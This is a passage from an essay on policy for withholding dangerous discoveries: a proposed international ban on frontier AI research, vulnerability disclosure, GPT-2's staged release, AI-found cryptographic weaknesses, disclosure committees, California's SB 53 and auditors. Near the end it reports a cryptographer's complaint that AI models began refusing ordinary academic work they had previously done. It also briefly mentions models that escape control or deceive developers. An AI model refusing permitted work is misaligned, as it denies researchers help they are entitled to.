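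He also expects that making frontier research a crime would lead investors to withdraw and most researchers to find other work. He informally estimates that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

Even at the upper figure, progress would be much slower. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a hundredfold improvement in efficiency would take about 42 years at 10% of the effort, instead of a little over four. If progress depended only on the square root of effort, because many researchers now duplicate one another's work, the same improvement would take about 13 years. However, these figures assume that people do all the research, and a secret project with enough chips and a model that can do research could make up for many missing scientists.

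### Rivals who have to agree first

The objection about competition is weaker against a treaty than against any company policy, because a developer loses much less of its lead if its competitors stop too. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The pause would be useful for longer only if nearly everyone joined or the coalition could stop those who did not.

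The drafters wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, replies that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a near miss, and proposes working toward an agreement in stages. The two countries could first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips within their own borders. They would then open secure lines between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The early steps would be worth taking even if the countries never agreed on limits.

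Waiting would make the proposed limits less effective, though. The drafters chose them to suit the methods of 2025. If methods improve threefold a year, a model trained at the upper limit at the end of 2026 would match one trained with about four times as much computing power using the earlier methods. The drafters also warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to monitor how people used existing models as well as how developers trained new ones. AI systems already do part of that research, so a treaty signed now would probably need more surveillance than the one they drafted.

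Under the draft's inspection rules, any country could request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours. But every member of the Executive Council must consent, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host no such veto, although Scher notes that no country has ever used its right under the convention to demand a short-notice inspection. The draft relies instead on each country's spies and lets both governments run their own checks.

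The draft allows sanctions against countries that refuse to stop and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities. MIRI argues that frightened states might attack anyway, and that agreed rules and other options would make this less likely. That is plausible, but under the draft a mistaken belief about what a data centre is doing could start a war.

### Who could still profit

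The treaty would restrict use as well as sharing, so no company could build a stronger model with a secret training method, at least not on monitored chips.

Some of the profit would remain. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier research but could go on selling access to their existing models, and no newcomer could legally train a better one. A ban could therefore protect the current leaders from new competitors. The effect might be modest, because 50 to 100 models had already passed the 10<sup>24</sup> limit by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Still, a company that lobbied for such a treaty might do so partly to limit competition.

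Everyone else would give up whatever better AI would have brought them, including cures and cheaper services that narrow systems could not provide. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss, as well as the losses to industry and the end of the American lead, but they think even a 10% chance of human extinction outweighs them.

### A gatekeeper with two vetoes

Research Controls would have more power over ideas than any company's infohazard coordinator. It would interpret the four categories, decide which work to ban, and change the definitions as the field developed. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China could each veto any decision.

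Neither the treaty nor Scher's later study settles where to draw the line between permitted and restricted research. Suppose a hospital's researchers find a way to train a cancer-detection model on a tenth of the usual data. Their purpose is legal, but if the method also works for general-purpose models, it is restricted. Often nobody will know whether it does until someone tries it on one, and that test may be illegal. Researchers could ask for a ruling, but the formal procedure handles disputes between countries.

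The record of past gatekeepers gives some reason for concern. While Morland was preparing his article, a member of Congress sent the Department of Energy some questions about plutonium production on his behalf, and the department classified the questions. Until 1996, the government used arms export rules to hold back private work on cryptography. The rules were meant to keep cryptography from enemies, but they also kept it from people who would have used it for defense. It now protects ordinary people's messages and bank accounts.

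Scher warns that governments could misuse his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Some of the measures could be made less intrusive. For example, an automated review of a company's code could report only whether it had found a violation, without showing the code to a foreign inspector.

Scher and colleagues give a bolder reply to the charge that their plan would help authoritarians. They argue that if nobody stops the race to superintelligence, a private company will probably build it with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They consider inspections of data centres and interviews with researchers a small danger by comparison. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that shared control, narrow powers and transparency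 would limit abuse.

The comparison is fair if superintelligence is coming soon. Someone who thinks it is far off or impossible will see the surveillance as a certain harm with no benefit to offset it. The disagreement is therefore more about how likely the catastrophe is than about secrecy.

The two vetoes protect against one kind of abuse, because neither country could use the gatekeeper to hold back the other while racing ahead itself. They offer less protection against an overly broad ban. Both governments would have to agree to lift it, and neither would have much reason to use its influence to help a few researchers whose harmless work had been banned.

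## Sharing with some people and not others

A treaty against dangerous AI research seems far off, so for now anyone with a dangerous finding has to decide whom to tell. In the power-station example, warning the defenders privately worked better than publication or silence whenever the defenders could build a defence. Companies and governments already share findings selectively in several ways, and they withhold different information in each.

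| Form | Who learns what | What stays hidden | What usually ends the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure of a software flaw | The software's maker gets the details at once | The flaw, from everyone else | A fix or a deadline |
| Staged release of a model | The public gets weaker versions first | The strongest version | The developer's decision, or somebody else's copy |
| Access without the model's files | Users send requests and receive answers | Weights, code and training method | A release, a theft or a competitor's equivalent |
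| Confidential report | A government or evaluator gets some or all of the evidence | The finding, and often its existence | An agreed announcement or a leak |

### Software flaws and the repair queue

Researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly tell its maker privately and set a date for publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. If the fix arrives in time, the team normally publishes the details 30 days after its release, so that users have time to install it.

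The deadline matters because a maker that could keep a flaw secret indefinitely might never fix it. Since 2025, Project Zero has also publicly named the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. Customers then know that a flaw is being kept secret and when the secrecy will end. Outsiders usually know less than that about an AI company's secrets.

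The arrangement depends on makers repairing flaws as fast as they are found, and AI now finds them faster than people repair them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck, in a critical review, counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%. The true rate may be higher, because some reports may be recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Even if it were five times as high, about four in five flaws would still be open.

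A fixed deadline works badly with a queue like that. If a volunteer project that can fix 10 flaws a month receives 100 reports on the same day, each with a 90-day deadline, it will have fixed 30 by the deadline, and the finder will publish the other 70 with no fix available. Waiting for all the repairs would take ten months, and by then an attacker with a similar model may have found many of the same flaws. Ranking the reports by danger and sending a tested patch with each one would help more, and a developer with a capable model could often do this.

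Rushed repairs can cause problems of their own. Tangermann (2026) recalls in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* that in November, researchers used AI to find a critical flaw in Java, a widely used programming language. Firms rushed to install patches over the next few days, and widespread outages followed.

### GPT-2 and the long wait for the full model

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the best-known case of a model released to the public in stages. On February 14, 2019, the company released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on November 5.

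OpenAI used the delay to study how GPT-2 could be misused, and let several research groups examine the full version before its public release. Cornell researchers found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the next-largest version. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that too low to rely on alone. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse by then.

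The lack of misuse may mean that the caution worked or that few criminals wanted the model. The second explanation looks more likely, since anyone could already download a version whose text was nearly as convincing. But OpenAI could not have known this in February, and learned it partly by releasing the smaller versions and watching what happened.

The secrecy also ended sooner than OpenAI intended. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had withheld the weights but published enough about the method for others to repeat it.

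Most frontier developers now keep the weights of their best models private. Users send requests over the internet and the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse a request, watch for abuse or close an account. It can't do any of this once anyone can download the weights. But outsiders can study only the model's answers, and the developer can change its mind about whom to help, as academic cryptographers learned in December 2026.

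### The attack that Anthropic published

The cryptographic findings of late 2026 are a good test of partial disclosure, because one company handled two findings in opposite ways within a week.

The finding it published concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points. The ones cryptographers use have hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to some other point is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in that many dimensions, even for a quantum computer. This makes lattices a good basis for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers that would break much of today's older cryptography. The US standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, both use lattices with extra internal structure. The structure makes them faster but might give an attacker something to exploit.

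On November 30 Anthropic released four papers with results found by an internal version of its Claude model. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. The company also released versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so readers can verify the reasoning without relying on Anthropic.

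Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a new panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group had seen the results before publication. The panel calculated that the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations even against the weakest settings of the new standards. 2<sup>1000</sup> has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level available and combine methods that rest on different mathematics.

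Publication carried some risk. The panel expects researchers to make the attack more efficient, which they can do only because they can read it. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, so a practical attack would matter a great deal. But nobody can use this one today, no large enough quantum computer exists, and designers of future systems now know which kind of structure to distrust. These benefits outweigh the risk, yet the strong version of infohazard absolutism would have forbidden publication.

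### A warning without the method

The other finding remains secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in private talks under way since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

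The public learned of this on December 2, when the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, because adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency did not name the companies or the algorithms.

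Three days later, the companies identified themselves in a joint statement as Anthropic and OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies said they would finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

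So the public learned about the remedy and had a reason to adopt it quickly, but didn't learn what the flaw was. This was possible because the remedy already existed and reveals little about the flaw. A software patch, by contrast, can reveal the flaw it repairs.

### A vacuum full of rumours

Rumours about the withheld details had circulated for two weeks before the lattice papers appeared. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* traces them partly to vague social media posts by the companies' employees. One cryptographer posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, but that it did not concern RSA, an older encryption method that much of the internet depends on. Elon Musk nevertheless told his followers that he had heard from a "few people" that an AI laboratory could break RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA.

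The leaks revealed that a secret existed but got its content wrong. Hinting is easy and may earn the author admiration, as Millidge argued about claims of dangerous ideas in general. When readers could not check the hints, they filled in the details themselves.

The official warning made the confusion worse for a few days because many people could not tell whether it referred to the lattice papers or to something else. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how the lack of information led to increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the weaknesses merely undermined some mathematical assumptions or broke a system completely.

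Markets reacted too. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. They add that a US official felt the need to tell them that people did not need to hoard food. The price movements do not show how dangerous the findings are, because investors were guessing. But some people lost money because they knew less than others, and anyone with access to the findings who foresaw the reaction could have profited. That is a good reason to record who learns a secret and when.

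Listing the systems that were safe would have helped attackers, because every reassurance narrows their search. If there are ten plausible targets and officials clear eight, an attacker knows to concentrate on the other two. The companies accepted this risk when they cleared the post-quantum standards, presumably because people would otherwise have hesitated to adopt them.

### What silence or publication would have done

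If Anthropic and OpenAI had told nobody, most organisations would have kept to their old schedules while adversaries went on storing messages. President Trump had signed an order in June that gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

The cost of that delay follows from a rule of thumb by the mathematician Michele Mosca. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years an organisation needs to replace its encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break the old kind. Some of the data will become readable too early if

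*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, but attackers will be able to break its encryption in 8. Attackers can store the records now and read them in year 8, so everything the hospital sends before it switches to new encryption is exposed. If the switch takes four years, four years of records are exposed, but if a warning persuades the hospital to switch within one year, only one year of records is. The hospital gets this benefit without needing to know anything about the flaw, even though nobody can read the records today.

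Silence also might not have lasted long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within the same few months, and they warned in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a less scrupulous lab had been the next to find one, its government could have read people's messages without those people knowing to switch.

Full publication would have let independent cryptographers check the results, tell everyone which systems to replace first and work out whether longer keys would help in the meantime. It would also have ended the rumours. But attackers would have received the method at the same time as everyone else, years before most organisations could finish replacing their systems. They could also have used it on all the messages they had already stored, which no later repair can protect.

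The missing fact is how practical the weaknesses are. If they are as impractical as the lattice attack, publishing them would have done little harm and the secrecy mainly caused a panic. If they are close to a working attack, publishing them would have been reckless. Either way, announcing the danger while withholding the method looks reasonable, at least for a limited time. It would look worse if the two companies had waited months for permission to warn people. They may have, since talks have reportedly been going on since the summer, but those talks were at first about general progress, and the companies have not disclosed when they found the specific weaknesses.

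### Who had no say

Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the US government about disclosure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the NSA. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer told the *Financial Times* the discovery was new and valid. That confirmation is valuable, but the centre is a close partner of the NSA, the agency whose judgment needed checking.

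Everyone else had to accept the decision. The makers of the affected software could not plan repairs for a flaw nobody would describe to them. Other countries' citizens use the same encryption as Americans, yet only the American government is known to have had a say in the timing. Academic cryptographers had some influence over the lattice papers through the review panel, but the joint statement on the secret weaknesses mentions no such panel.

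Confiding in the NSA was sensible in one way. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the most advanced models and handle an encryption crisis. But the NSA also breaks codes, and an unpublished weakness in other countries' encryption is useful to it until those countries switch. To its credit, the agency urged people to switch even though this made some of its own spying harder. It still has an interest in learning of every such weakness early and limiting who else looks for them, so a private report gives the method to an organisation with both a reason and the means to use it.

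The disagreement soon moved from the findings to the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who shared the 2012 Turing Award for founding work in cryptography, had anticipated this in her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She welcomed cautious disclosure when defenders need time but distinguished it from "slowing down scientific discovery itself". People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If researchers stop trying, the weaknesses remain and only adversaries look for them. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as *Fortune* disclosed beside the article.

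Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement to argue that their own research was justified. They have an obvious stake in that conclusion, and her argument does not support everything they did. She credits open scrutiny with making cryptography strong, and the withheld findings lack that scrutiny. Her reasoning justifies a delay while defenders act, but it would be hard to use it to justify keeping the methods secret after the threatened systems are gone.

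Officials could answer that completing an attack gives spies something to copy from the company's computers. This is a good objection if rivals would take years to find the attack themselves, but not if they are only a few months behind. Two American companies found it separately, which suggests the gap is short. However, no foreign laboratory is known to match either company's models, so China may take longer.

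The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* lists rules that the NSA was considering, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial AI users could do. On December 8, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency denied it was slowing AI.

On the same day, Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, published a protest titled *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026). He writes that frontier models had begun refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic work that the same models would have done weeks before. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but he fears the restrictions will end independent research on codes, as the NSA has wanted to do at various times for half a century.

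Some of the refusals that colleagues described to Grubbs may be clumsy rather than deliberate, but the restrictions are company policy. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Grubbs adds that Anthropic announced much broader limits while he was writing. His political point, which does not depend on anyone's intentions, is that a cryptographer who relies on an AI model in 2026 needs the continuing permission of a company that has reasons to listen to its government. In 1990, a cryptographer needed a pencil and a library, which no agency could easily take away.

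### A committee and a public log

Someone will have to make such decisions again, so it matters whether outsiders can check them. The most detailed procedure comes from Navaie, whose July 2026 code for safety research sets out four levels of disclosure:

- **Public.** Researchers release code, data, tests and results.
- **Public with redactions.** They remove the dangerous details and record why.
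- **Controlled access.** Vetted outsiders see the sensitive parts and agree to conditions.
- **Delayed release.** Researchers announce now that they are withholding something and release it when the risk has fallen or a defence exists.

None of the levels allows researchers to hide that a restriction exists. Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where a company can keep its manufacturing process secret but has to publish evidence about whether the drug works and what harm it does.

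Each restriction would need approval from a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. The committee would have to write down who could misuse the material and in what way, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would prevent it, which level applies, and when they will reconsider. If any of these five parts is missing, the committee should refuse the restriction. Whoever wants secrecy has to justify it, as under Millidge's conditions.

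The members would sign a public log entry that gives the level, the kinds of material withheld and the date for reconsideration. Anyone could challenge the restriction as too broad, too poorly supported or out of date, or challenge the committee as too dependent on the researchers. A new committee would then decide, and at least half its members would have taken no part in the first decision.

Navaie wrote the code for AI safety research, but it applies easily to the December findings. The joint statement supplied part of a log entry by disclosing that a restriction existed, roughly what it covered and what defenders could do. It named no reviewers and gave no date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. A sentence such as "we will review this decision in January 2028, or when most internet traffic has moved to the new standards" would have revealed almost nothing to attackers and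 given the public a commitment to hold the companies to.

A log carries some risk, because an entry such as "restricted: a training method" is itself an idea hazard. Project Zero's practice suggests that the risk is tolerable for software, where everyone already assumes that large programs have flaws. It may be greater for a surprising capability insight. The committee could use vaguer categories in such cases, though very vague ones would make the log useless.

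The procedure is only a proposal, and laboratories could manipulate it. Where the relevant knowledge is confidential, Navaie lets a company's own safety team replace the outside expert. The lead researcher and a colleague could then outvote the independent reviewer on a committee of three. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk, and anything weightier, still require a named external reviewer, but the procedure does not specify who appoints one, so a company could choose someone who hopes for more work.

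Navaie anticipates some of this. Funders and conferences would pick claims for independent checking by lottery, so that a laboratory could not steer the checkers towards its best work, and researchers would have to disclose any special access that outsiders lack. He admits that a laboratory that is alone in adopting the code takes on a burden its competitors avoid. He therefore wants conferences to require compliance before they accept important safety papers, and regulators to build similar requirements into standards and government purchasing. Funders would set aside 5% to 10% of their safety-research budgets for outside teams that try to refute prominent claims, so that no laboratory has to pay for the checking alone. Conference requirements matter a great deal to university researchers but less to a company that no longer cares much about publishing.

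### California's law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been law since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

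The law itself provides for partial disclosure. A company may remove material from its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports go to the state but do not become public records, and from 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify companies.

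The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and report back every month. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR is not a protected recipient, so the law would not obviously have protected messages to METR, even if all the claims by the three researchers OpenAI dismissed are true.

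The incidents SB 53 covers are mostly cases in which a model causes harm, escapes control or deceives its developer. A discovery about encryption would not clearly count as one, so the law probably did not entitle California to be told about the December findings.

Companies could weaken SB 53 without breaking it. Each company writes its own safety plan, and can make the plan easy to follow by promising little. Companies also have broad permission to redact trade secrets, and few people at an emergency office can judge whether a redaction about model training is justified. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on chips. The law's main strength is that it is now unlawful for a company to make a false statement about catastrophic risk or break a promise in its published plan.

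### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, referred to the accord on December 5 when he called on the companies to act responsibly over encryption.

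This promise was still unfulfilled at the start of December. The schedule is awkward because the companies will choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. The three checks compare as follows.

| Check | Status | Who could see a secret | How the companies could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navaie's committee and log | Proposal | Committee members and vetted outsiders; everyone sees that a restriction exists | By choosing compliant reviewers or writing vague log entries |
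| SB 53 | Law | State officials, for incidents and risk summaries | By promising little and redacting a lot |
| Outside auditors under the accord | Voluntary promise | The auditors, as far as each company allows | By hiring, paying and replacing the auditors |

Auditors have a reason to please a company that selects and pays them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters at factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their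 pollution.

The accord's task force could copy that design by collecting a fee from all six companies and drawing the auditors by lot. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second auditor can repeat a pollution reading the next day, because no measurement can confirm a judgment that a training method is too dangerous to publish. Few people outside the developers can assess a frontier model, either. A lottery among three firms that all hope to win business from the same six companies would change their incentives much less than a lottery among dozens.

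The government is not neutral either. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that the arrangement resembles "a secret regulatory regime". He considers this smart and proactive, and it may have kept dangerous models off the market. But a company whose model the government blocks in secret cannot easily appeal to the public, and a company that gets favourable treatment has no reason to mention it. An auditor who reports only to the company and the task force would fix neither problem. A public log of how many models the government has reviewed, delayed and cleared would reveal no methods, and it would at least let outsiders ask why the numbers changed.
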